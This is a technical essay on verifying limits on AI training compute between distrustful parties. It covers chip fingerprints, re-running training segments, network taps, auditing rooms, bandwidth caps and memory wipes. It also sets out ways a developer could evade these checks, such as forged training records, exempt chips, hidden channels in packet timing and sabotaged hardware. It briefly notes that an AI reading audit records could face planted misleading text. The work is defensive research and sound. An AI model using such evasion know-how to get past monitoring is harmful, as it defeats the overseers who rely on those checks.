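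A member in trouble can also pledge less. UniBE (2026) reported that the University of Bern cut its processor pledge for April 2026 to 1,000 HS23, although it had about 8,000 cores online. At roughly ten HS23 per core, those machines could supply about 80 times the pledge. Bern can now meet its pledge easily, so its compliance record will be almost no guide to how much it could contribute. One defence is to tie pledges to something the member values. The draft actions for the grid listed in Britton (2024) include monitoring pledges against each member's share of an experiment's authors. The American share of ALICE's computing is due to fall from 8.2% to 7.2%, in step with a drop from 44 to 39 in the number of scientists used to set the American contribution.

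Most shortfalls have mundane causes. Nordic sites received tape late in 2023 because of delays at IBM and borrowed some from other projects in the meantime, according to their joint committee (NLCG, 2023). The American group could not buy hardware from its 2025 budget, and ALICE-USA (2026) blamed a "budget and AI price disaster" for upsetting its plan for 2026. A site that persistently fell short could in principle lose its membership, since the annexes to WLCG's *Sample MoU* set minimum levels of computing and service for members. So far the grid has had plenty of spare capacity, and Campana (2024) put the extra that experiments get at its sites at more than 40%.

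All of this assumes that sites report more or less honestly, which is a fair assumption when they gain so little by lying. A site that claimed work it hadn't done would have to explain the missing results. Sites have a better opportunity to cheat with the benchmark score, because a site that overstates its score by 10% can meet its pledge with 9% fewer machines. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which ATLAS sends the benchmark to sites as a grid job and compares the result with the score they reported. A site determined to cheat might still recognise the job and run it on its best machine.

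### Sending the same job twice

Volunteer projects can't rely on that goodwill, because anyone with a home computer can join. BOINC is software that lets scientists divide a large computation among volunteers, who earn a public score, called credit, for their work. Some volunteers have faulty machines, and others return made-up results to collect credit.

When BOINC cannot check a job's results more directly, it sends the same job to two unrelated computers. If their results agree, the server accepts them. If not, it sends out more copies until enough results match or it reaches a limit. The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between chips, which also arise when a verifier re-runs training. Choosing unrelated computers makes it hard for cheats to cooperate. If 5% of volunteers were colluding and the server paired computers at random, two of them would share a job only 0.25%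 of the time.

Duplicating every job at least halves the pool's capacity, so *BOINC* (2019) describes a version called adaptive replication that duplicates fewer jobs. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has got right with a given program. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. If it duplicates one job in twenty, the average number of runs per job falls from two to about 1.05. According to the paper, the share of wrong results can stay low even with malicious volunteers.

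A low share of errors is good enough for most science, where one bad result in thousands does little harm. It is less reassuring when a single false result is enough to breach a commitment. A cheat could build up a good record and then lie once, with a 5% chance that the server duplicates that job. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, the penalty would have to exceed twenty times the gain. A volunteer who cheats gains a few points of credit and risks losing them and having to earn the server's trust again, but a developer hiding a valuable training run has much more to gain.

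### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

Comparing results works badly for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so two computers running the same model correctly would write different answers to the same question. The company Prime Intellect ran into this problem when it trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Outsiders supplied the computers that generated the answers. An outsider could save money by secretly running a smaller model or storing the weights with fewer digits, and the text would still look plausible.

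Prime Intellect's defence is called TOPLOC. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which depend on its weights, the prompt and the precision of the arithmetic. The contributor sends a compact fingerprint of these numbers along with the answer. A verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers with the fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint still matches when the numbers differ slightly, so an honest contributor can use a different chip from the verifier's.

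The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 megabytes for a million tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the space the raw numbers would need. Checking is also much faster than writing, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens together, whereas the contributor had to produce them one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a speed-up of up to 100 times. At that speed, checking everything would add 1% to the computation, compared with 100% for sending each job twice. Prime Intellect can reduce this further by checking batches at random, paying for valid ones and penalising invalid ones.

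*TOPLOC* (2025) reports that, in its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected changes to the model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. That is a strong result, but it covers only the kinds of tampering they tried. It also doesn't prove that false alarms never happen, since a thousand honest trials without one would still be compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongly rejected batches in every million. TOPLOC's fingerprint shows which model processed a text but not whether the contributor chose each word fairly, so Prime Intellect checks that separately.

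A more basic obstacle between rivals is that the verifier needs the model's weights to recompute the numbers. Prime Intellect has the weights because it gave the model to its contributors, but a competitor would not have them.

### The machines outside the pool

Grid accounting can detect that a member supplied too little work, and BOINC and TOPLOC can detect false work, but none of them would reveal what a member did with the rest of its machines. Suppose one of the two developers has 40 million chip-hours in a quarter and pledges 4 million to a joint safety project. Even if it delivers all 4 million and every result passes every check, it still has 36 million left, more than the 28 million it needs for a forbidden training run.

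The physicists' own accounts omit some real work for innocent reasons. In 2025 the American ALICE group used nearly 140,000 node-hours on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Berkeley, and about 80% of that, or roughly 112,000 node-hours, went to the grid. Chakaberia notes in the tables that the group does not run accounting there. Nobody minds, because the unrecorded work is extra computing for the pool. Under a limit on compute, that much unrecorded use would be what the other side was worried about.

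If an inspector has counted the chips, verified work can still help show how much computing is left for other uses. If verified work took up 20 million of the 22 million chip-hours at the 10,000-chip site, only 2 million would be left. This calculation depends on knowing how fast the chips can do the verified work. Unlike a grid site, which gains by overstating the speed of its machines, this developer would gain by understating it. If the work really took half the time claimed, the developer would have another 10 million chip-hours for other uses.

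## Checking a limit on training by re-running parts of it

A verifier can check a limit on training compute only if it can connect a developer's chips to the work they did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, and its owner must produce a training record that accounts for every fingerprint. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then re-run parts of the recorded training to test whether the records are true. Shavit assumed that the owner is a covert adversary and presented the plan as a design with unsolved problems. The largest is that a convincingly forged training record would defeat the rest of the scheme.

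### What the chip and its owner record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and puts one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards, so each chip always holds a current piece of the model. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the shard to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in the weights of a model within the limit just before each copy.

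An inspector can learn nothing from the hash of a single shard. The owner therefore keeps a record of every training run and gives the verifier hashes of its contents. The record contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. For each shard hash on a chip, the owner must identify the run that produced it. This applies to small runs too, because a shard from a small run looks the same as a shard from a forbidden one.

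Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory that records who owns each one. They check the chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Checking the serial number also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. Inspectors need to examine the chip physically because an owner with unlimited access can defeat its electronic protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

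### How many chips to inspect

A forbidden run occupies many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Suppose a developer owns C chips that each perform a operations a day, and a run of H operations lasts T days. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random took part with probability H/(aTC). If a chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, the chance that it has saved at least one after m days is 1 − e^(−fm). Each inspected chip therefore exposes the run with probability

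q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm))

If the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations and a developer has 100,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, a year-long run that reaches the ceiling would use about 3,200 of them. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one after a month, so q is about 3%. By the usual sampling formula, inspecting about 75 chips over the year gives a 90% chance of finding the run.

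Shavit used the same assumptions to calculate the number of inspections per year for training runs of several sizes. A dash means that the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3, a 2020 language model) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
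| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

Larger runs are much easier to find. Shavit also estimated the staff needed to find a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as those in the table. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same arithmetic, finding a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23 inspectors. Treating the world's chips as one pool also covers runs split among firms that each contribute a small part.

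A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more rounds to find them. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

Shavit's 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. A fingerprint from the first 10²⁶ operations doesn't show a breach, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. To catch a run of 10²⁶ operations with the same confidence, the parties would have to set the limit at 5 × 10²⁵ and inspect about twice as many chips.

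Exempting chips from logging could weaken the scheme more. The firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt. If a developer with 100,000 chips may exempt 10,000 of them, those chips could complete a forbidden run in nearly four months without leaving a fingerprint. Many older chips also lack the security features that the scheme requires.

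### Repeating one segment at a time

Shavit took the method for testing a training record from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), where it was meant to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief may have the final weights but not the history of the training that produced them. During training, the owner saves checkpoints at regular intervals and lists the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow with the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints usually leaves a large jump.

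Repeating the whole run would be close to useless as a check. Jia and colleagues trained a small image-recognition model for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The two sets of final weights were 95.5% as far apart as those of two models trained independently. When they repeated a single step, the difference was only 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models.

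The differences come from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and they divide long sums among many small processors. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design and on how the data is arranged in memory. Each training step starts from the slightly different weights produced by the previous one, so the differences build up.

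Software settings meant to remove this randomness reduced the difference over a whole run from 95.5% to 56.9% for one model but did not reduce it for a larger one. They also slowed training and made the model less accurate.

The verifier therefore has to allow a tolerance. Suppose honest re-runs of a segment usually end within 2% of the recorded result but occasionally miss by 4%. A tolerance of 3% would raise false alarms, while one of 5% would make it easier for a forger to pass off steps that never took place. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forgers could exploit both the tolerance and the practice of checking only selected segments, using less computation than honest training. It concluded that a provably robust check would require a better understanding of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*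 (2024) still listed the problem as unsolved.

A compute ceiling makes the verifier's job even harder. The thief in an ownership dispute wants to avoid the work of training, so forging a training record is useless to him if it takes more compute than real training. A developer hiding a forbidden run already knows its true history and might willingly use twice the original compute to forge a different one. However, Shavit points out that the developer must commit to its record before it knows which tests the inspectors will use, and they can keep some of those tests secret.

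### Committing before the draw

Several later designs make the trainer commit to its record before segments are drawn at random, as Karamuk and colleagues do with other data. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then selects segments at random, for example by using the hash of the next block on a blockchain, so a forger can no longer steer the choice by controlling which segments show the largest changes. The trainer keeps the selected segments and deletes the others, saving a great deal of storage. The verifier still has to tolerate some mismatch, but measures it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

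*OVIG* (2026) adds a rule that both sides must be able to work out, before training begins, which data every part of the run will use. Shavit had suggested something similar, because a developer that names its data in advance cannot later invent data that lead to the weights on its chips.

When the parties are rivals, an inspector might also be dishonest. *SEDULity* (2025), which uses training as the work behind a blockchain, has several verifiers each re-run randomly chosen stages of the training. If one reports that a stage is false, the others re-run it too, so they do not have to trust the accusation. But they compare only hashes of the weights, so the method works only if an honest re-run gives exactly the same weights.

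### Getting identical bits

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes different chips add numbers in the same order. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a sum of products. The software lets a chip work on many entries at once but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. An honest re-run therefore matches the original to the last bit, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences.

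Fixing the order of the sums slows training, because a chip is fastest when it can split them up freely. With the order fixed, training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Adapting an existing model with eight billion weights took 126% longer on a larger version of the A100. The slowdown affects the whole original run, since a re-run can match only if the original also used the fixed order. On a run of 28 million chip-hours, a 67% slowdown would add nearly 19 million chip-hours.

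These tests also differ greatly from the runs that a ceiling would cover. The 2025 version of Verde handled only 32-bit numbers and a single chip on each side, whereas big runs use thousands of chips and often use numbers with fewer bits. Arun and colleagues expected the same principle to work across many chips but left that for later.

Arun and colleagues compared their method with the one in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which does the arithmetic with extra digits, rounds the result, and records some of the rounding decisions so that the verifier can copy them. They report that this slows training by only 20 to 40%, but that a model with 1.5 billion weights produces 18 megabytes of rounding decisions per step. That is 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps, which seems manageable. Their stronger objection is that rounding errors are not guaranteed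 to stay within the extra digits. Cryptographic proofs would avoid re-execution, but Arun and colleagues say that making one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work.

Verde also offers a way to settle disagreements when two computers run the same training job and get different results. A referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints and finds the first interval in which they differ. Both computers repeat that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and this continues until the referee has narrowed the difference to a single step and then to a single operation. The referee needs to run only that operation to see which computer is wrong. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each computer repeats less than 6% of its original work.

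When a re-run fails, a developer and its inspectors might argue about whether the cause was a forged checkpoint or a difference in software. They could use the same search to find the one small calculation they need to examine.

### A long run, worked through

Suppose the suspected developer declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations with 100,000 training steps, and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments of about 17,000 chip-hours each. Inspectors choose 30 at random and re-run them, using 500,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the original compute. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take three weeks to do this.

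If a tenth of the segments are false, those 30 checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. If only ten of the 1,000 are false, the chance drops to 26%. To raise it to 95%, inspectors would need to re-run about 260 segments, using more than a quarter of the original compute.

Shorter segments greatly reduce the compute needed for checks. With a checkpoint every ten steps, there are 10,000 segments, and the same amount of false training now fills 100 of them. Inspectors can re-run 300 segments using 3% of the training compute and have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Shorter segments also leave less time for rounding differences to build up.

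The drawback is the storage that checkpoints need. For a model with a trillion weights, a usable checkpoint needs about six terabytes, because it must include both the weights and the running averages that a common training method keeps for each weight. A thousand checkpoints need 6 petabytes, and ten thousand need 60. To limit this, the developer could follow *SciCheck* and commit to 1,000 checkpoints at a time, wait for the random selection, and delete those not selected.

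The number of false segments depends on how the developer distributes the hidden operations. If the developer really used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it must hide 6 × 10²⁵ of them in this record. If it spreads them evenly, every segment is false and one good re-run exposes the breach. If it concentrates them in ten segments of 100 steps, each must contain about 100 times its declared work, and the weights will probably change far more than in neighbouring segments. Inspectors should therefore re-run the segments with the largest changes as well as a random selection.

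Neither developer would let the other load its checkpoints. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, with no outside connection or permanent storage, that both sides have reason to trust. Inspectors give it the hashes of the segments they have chosen, and the developer supplies the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, re-runs the segments and reports only whether they passed. It may need several types of chip, because a developer's own hardware can be hard to imitate.

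### Cheap tests for every segment

Re-running segments takes a lot of compute, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for tests that a verifier could apply to every segment (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023). A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier therefore checks whether each checkpoint shows the advantage on the text that the developer says came just before it. A made-up checkpoint usually won't show this advantage.

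They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with a training run of 18,000 steps divided into 18 segments. By testing 1% of the text in each segment, they could identify fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones. They estimated that their new tests would use 1.3% of the training compute.

The method also derives the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document changes the entire order, so a developer cannot keep its checkpoints and claim they came from a more acceptable dataset. The data must exist before training on them begins, so the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning of the kind used for INTELLECT-2, where the model's own answers become training material.

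The text test cannot detect hidden extra data, because the verifier has no copy of the hidden text to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The text test missed the addition, but the weights changed by an unusually large amount in that segment, and a re-run confirmed that the record was false. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape both checks. This could matter a great deal for a promise not to use certain data, but it hardly matters for a compute ceiling, since adding 50% to ten segments out of 1,000 makes the run only 0.5% longer.

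### Inflated, divided and missing runs

A developer may also overstate how much training it did, to explain chip-hours spent on a secret run. Choi and colleagues tested runs that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment. Using the same small sample of text, they made an upper estimate of how much data was missing, which a verifier could use to decide which segments were worth re-running.

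It is harder to catch a developer that did all the declared training but exaggerates how long it took. In the worked example, the re-run implies that the whole job needs about 17 million chip-hours. If the developer has logged 25 million, it must explain the other 8 million, and it can blame crashes or a slow network. It could also write deliberately inefficient code, which would run just as slowly for the inspectors. They would then have to show that a faster program gives the same result. A requirement to use Verde's slower arithmetic could also let the developer overstate its training time. If it found a way to get the same bits at normal speed, a job declared at the 67% slowdown would leave 40% of the declared time free.

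A simpler way to evade the limit is to divide a run. A developer could report 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as three runs of 4 × 10²⁵, each starting from the weights where the last one stopped, and each would pass when inspectors re-ran parts of it. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can regenerate them. But this would prevent developers from building on earlier models, which they have good reasons to do. Jia and colleagues allow it if the earlier model has its own verified record, and the verifier can then add up the compute along the chain.

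The parties also need to settle in advance how to count compute when a developer trains two models separately and uses their outputs as training data for a third. No run starts from another's weights, but the third model benefits from the compute spent on all three. The verifier can add up that compute only if the agreement counts it and the records show where the data came from.

Shavit's scheme can also expose a run missing from the developer's records, because a sampled chip may hold a fingerprint that matches nothing in those records. If the chips don't keep fingerprints, the verifier needs some other trace of what the site computed, such as a copy of the traffic between its machines.

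## Monitoring a declared data centre that neither side trusts

A developer can hide its chips' activity more easily than the traffic on its cables. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya at MIRI, describes a scheme for monitoring the cables. Devices on them record all the traffic as hashes, the developer keeps the contents, and inspectors later check a random sample inside the data centre. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the prover is a government working with all its companies and the verifier is a rival government that would steal the prover's models if it could.

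### From the cable to the hash

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the suspected developer's data centre. The question travels along a cable to a group of a few hundred AI chips, called a pod, and the reply leaves by the same cable. A network tap copies everything that passes, divides it into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group. The tap can't distinguish the question from other customers' messages, file transfers or engineers' commands.

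Only the hashes leave the building, along an optical fibre that splits in two so that both sides receive and store the same signal. Each side records the arrival time itself, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

The developer then stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing the hashes for each request or file. At this stage the manifest is unverified, but the hashes already commit the developer to the customer's reply.

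### The challenge and the auditing room

Some weeks later the verifier picks stored hashes at random, and one of them covers the customer's reply. The verifier sends its selection over a one-way link into an isolated room inside the data centre. The developer supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation. Three small computer clusters in the room, each from a different supplier, receive identical copies. One cluster belongs to the developer, one to the verifier and one to a third party.

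Each cluster hashes the traffic, compares the result with the verifier's hash, and reassembles the question and reply. It then runs the declared model on the question again. Rounding differences can spoil a re-run, so the developer must have recorded the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips were processing together. Only the number of requests, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment.

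If the reply matches, the clusters check whether the work was allowed. They can look up the model on an agreed list, or test whether a computation labelled as inference was really training. Some of these judgements may need an AI system to read the records, and Cankaya notes that it would have to resist text planted there to mislead it. The parties can also recheck old records with better software, so a party that cheats risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

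The clusters then compare verdicts and release a very short result to both sides. If they find nothing wrong, the result may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If they find a violation, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the contents.

Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. About 3,000 checks are still enough to expose a false share of one in a thousand, but that share amounts to 17 million requests a day. Sampling is therefore much better suited to finding large hidden workloads, such as training, than to finding rare misuse. If 17,000 requests a day broke the rules, the same 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of including one.

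### When a check fails

The developer fails the challenge if it can't produce the traffic behind a hash, or if the traffic it produces gives a different hash. It is responsible for either failure because it promised to keep that record. Cankaya accepts, though, that a cosmic ray can flip a bit and corrupt a hash even when the developer is honest.

A re-run that gives the wrong reply is harder to interpret. The record is intact, but the developer may have used a different model, logged false settings or had a technical fault.

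The clusters may also disagree with one another, in which case the room releases no verdict and an investigation begins. Both the verifier and the developer are suspects, because either could have tampered with a cluster. A dishonest verifier could also cause failures on purpose to send information to the outside world, at one bit per failure. The parties would therefore agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate. Cankaya leaves open how an investigation should distinguish malice from malfunction.

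### Why neither side needs the other's chips

Rival governments would struggle to agree on a chip that both could trust. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

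In Cankaya's scheme, each side trusts only its own devices and checks the other side's from outside. The parts that both sides must inspect do no computing. One such part, an optical splitter, can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that light entering one leaves through both. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope or take one to a laboratory without warning.

For example, the verifier trusts the tap that sends it hashes, but the developer fears that the tap will smuggle out customer data through slight variations in the light or the timing of the signal. The developer therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to electricity and back and sends the hashes on at times the developer chooses. This removes the hidden variations, but the verifier then fears that the developer has changed the hashes. A second splitter therefore returns a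 copy of the outgoing signal to the tap, which compares it with the hashes it originally sent.

Another difficulty is that the auditing room needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for even their owner to secure fully. Each side therefore pairs them with a small, simple controller. The controller gives the chips the customer's question, then compares their answer with the recorded reply. The chips never receive the recorded reply, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

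This monitoring doesn't help if somebody can run an extra cable out of the building, so Cankaya's scheme also depends on cameras or guards, inspections of the wiring, and sensors that detect unexpected radio or sound signals from the servers.

### A gateway at the edge of the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out one part of the scheme in detail. It proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic in both directions, which commits the developer to everything it sent in or took out.

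Packets also have headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, and some header fields can hold arbitrary numbers. To stop the developer from hiding messages in these fields or in the timing of packets, the gateway overwrites the fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

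The developer also needs protection, because the verifier could guess what a hash covers. A single-token message in a standard format has only about 200,000 possible contents. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many packets.

They also estimated that, in the worst case, a site with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The true volume should be much smaller, because they counted 200 bytes of formatting with every token.

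The gateway doesn't re-run anything or check whether the work was allowed. It also can't detect a hidden transmitter or a second data centre. Most importantly, it doesn't record traffic between the chips inside the data centre, so a developer could train a secret model there without the gateway registering it. The developer would then have trouble getting the model out or serving customers with it, because the traffic through the gateway would not match any declared computation.

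To detect the training itself, a verifier could put taps on the internal cables. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these would cost about 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on the outside links. Internal traffic is so heavy that the taps would probably record only random samples of it. Taps between racks (cabinets of servers) would also miss traffic between chips in the same rack. Those connections are often copper, and an optical splitter can't copy their signals. Cankaya expects a tap for copper to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

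### Making the cables too slow for training

A verifier can also limit how fast data moves between racks, without reading it. When a training run spans many racks, the racks have to keep exchanging their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per change, each exchange is a terabyte. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the cables between racks at 400 gigabytes a second, so a terabyte takes 2.5 seconds. It would take nearly three hours over ordinary copper connections at 100 megabytes a second, and 116 days at a limit of 100 kilobytes a second.

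Answering customers needs far less bandwidth. In May 2025 Google reported that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month. The essay divides that total among the equivalent of about three million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, its estimate of what Google had in late 2025. With 100 chips to a rack, each rack would process some 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, per second. By October 2025 Google was reporting about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, which would raise the figure to about 55 kilobytes per second. The limit of 100 kilobytes per second would leave room for a text service but not for one that streams video.

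Bandwidth limits are attractive because they are simple and reveal almost nothing about the developer's work. According to the essay, a government could install them securely with a year's notice, but they would probably not slow training much on their own. Developers can already exchange updates less often and compress them, and each method cuts traffic by a factor of a hundred or more. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, which the limits are designed to allow.

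According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a verifier would need at least one stronger measure to slow training substantially with current algorithms. The verifier could show that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the site's computing or memory, wipe the memory every few minutes, or re-run outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything hidden. The essay guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around any of these, unless AI systems were speeding up the research.

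Accounting for 95% of chip-hours might be enough to slow a whole industry, but it would not be enough to enforce the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. At the 10,000-chip site described earlier, the remaining 5% is about 1.1 million chip-hours a quarter, a small fraction of the 28 million that a forbidden run needs. At a site with a million chips, the remaining 5% is about 110 million chip-hours, enough for nearly four such runs if the developer could coordinate the chips.

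### Filling the memory

Wiping memory removes any secret model that a developer has stored on its machines. The developer then reloads only approved models, over a fast link reserved for them. Wiping works well with a bandwidth limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, an undeclared file of 3 gigabytes takes more than eight hours to bring in, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it was complete.

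The verifier has the machine fill every available memory location with data that both sides can calculate from a short starting value, because the machine could falsely report that its memory was empty. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to answer. A machine that used the space for something else would have to recalculate the missing data, which the procedure makes too slow to finish in time.

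The engineering firm Amodo Design has tried this, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes the first experiments. Each stored value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes. The test server's processor could compute about 41 million hashes a second, or 41,000 in the millisecond allowed for an answer. The engineers therefore arranged the calculation so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

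This protection makes filling the memory slow. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single block would take 61 hours and 9.1 trillion hashes, more than 2,000 for each value kept. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks and filling them in parallel is much faster. samdorey estimates, by scaling up from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, that filling one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

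Disks are the bottleneck. A one-terabyte drive started at its advertised speed but soon slowed, and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a single GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take around 24 hours. This figure is an estimate, though online discussion sometimes presents it as a measured time for a full rack. Filling several drives at once might shorten the time, and so would moving the disks out of the racks.

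Even at 43 minutes, a wipe takes too long to run every few minutes. Wiping the machines once a day would take up 3% of their time, and wiping them after every hour of work would take up over 40%.

A wipe must also be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the requirement at more than 99.99% of a rack's memory, because the remainder could otherwise hold a small model. In its first full demonstration, on a small Raspberry Pi computer, Amodo erased the attached disk and just over 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, leaving up to 5% untouched. samdorey expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than one gibibyte on larger machines. All the devices must be full at once, or a cheat could move data from one to another. This includes the network switches, whose memory Amodo had not yet worked out how to wipe.

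### Putting the monitor in the chip

A monitor inside the chip could record work that never reaches a cable. Many processors already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a version of this. Relying on the statement requires trusting the manufacturer's design and its handling of the signing keys, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. A Chinese inspector would also have to rely on an American company to report honestly on American data centres. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to accept that.

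A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that certifies what the chip has done. The designers would publish the second processor's plans for all parties to examine, but this wouldn't prove that a factory had followed them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chip manufacturing that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A software update also can't repair a sabotaged chip.

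| | What a verifier must trust | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and an auditing room | Its own devices, simple optical parts and physical security | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for outside taps, about 0.2–1.5% for internal ones, plus the room and guards | Weeks or months is the aim, but nobody has tested the whole system |
| Trusted execution environments | The chip's manufacturer and its signing keys | Little extra hardware where the chips already have them | Available on recent chips, missing from many older ones |
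| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The second processor's design and factory, and the case | No firm estimate, but every chip needs new hardware | Probably years |

The choice partly depends on how soon the parties need an answer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests using quickly installed measures first and replacing them with sturdier on-chip monitoring after about two years.

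### Leaked secrets and hidden channels

A developer's main worry will probably be the auditing room, where a rival's computers process its weights and its customers' data. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text describing a new training method would take about 16 seconds. Cankaya concedes that even a few leaked bits could matter here, but replies that the room may be as small as three racks, so the parties can guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre, and that nothing leaves until the clusters agree.

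Cankaya's backup plan would use zero-knowledge proofs, so the rival's computers would have no access to the data. A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that a computation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the private data. Proving a whole training run would take far too much compute, but inspectors need proofs only for samples. In one test, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hundred chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false.

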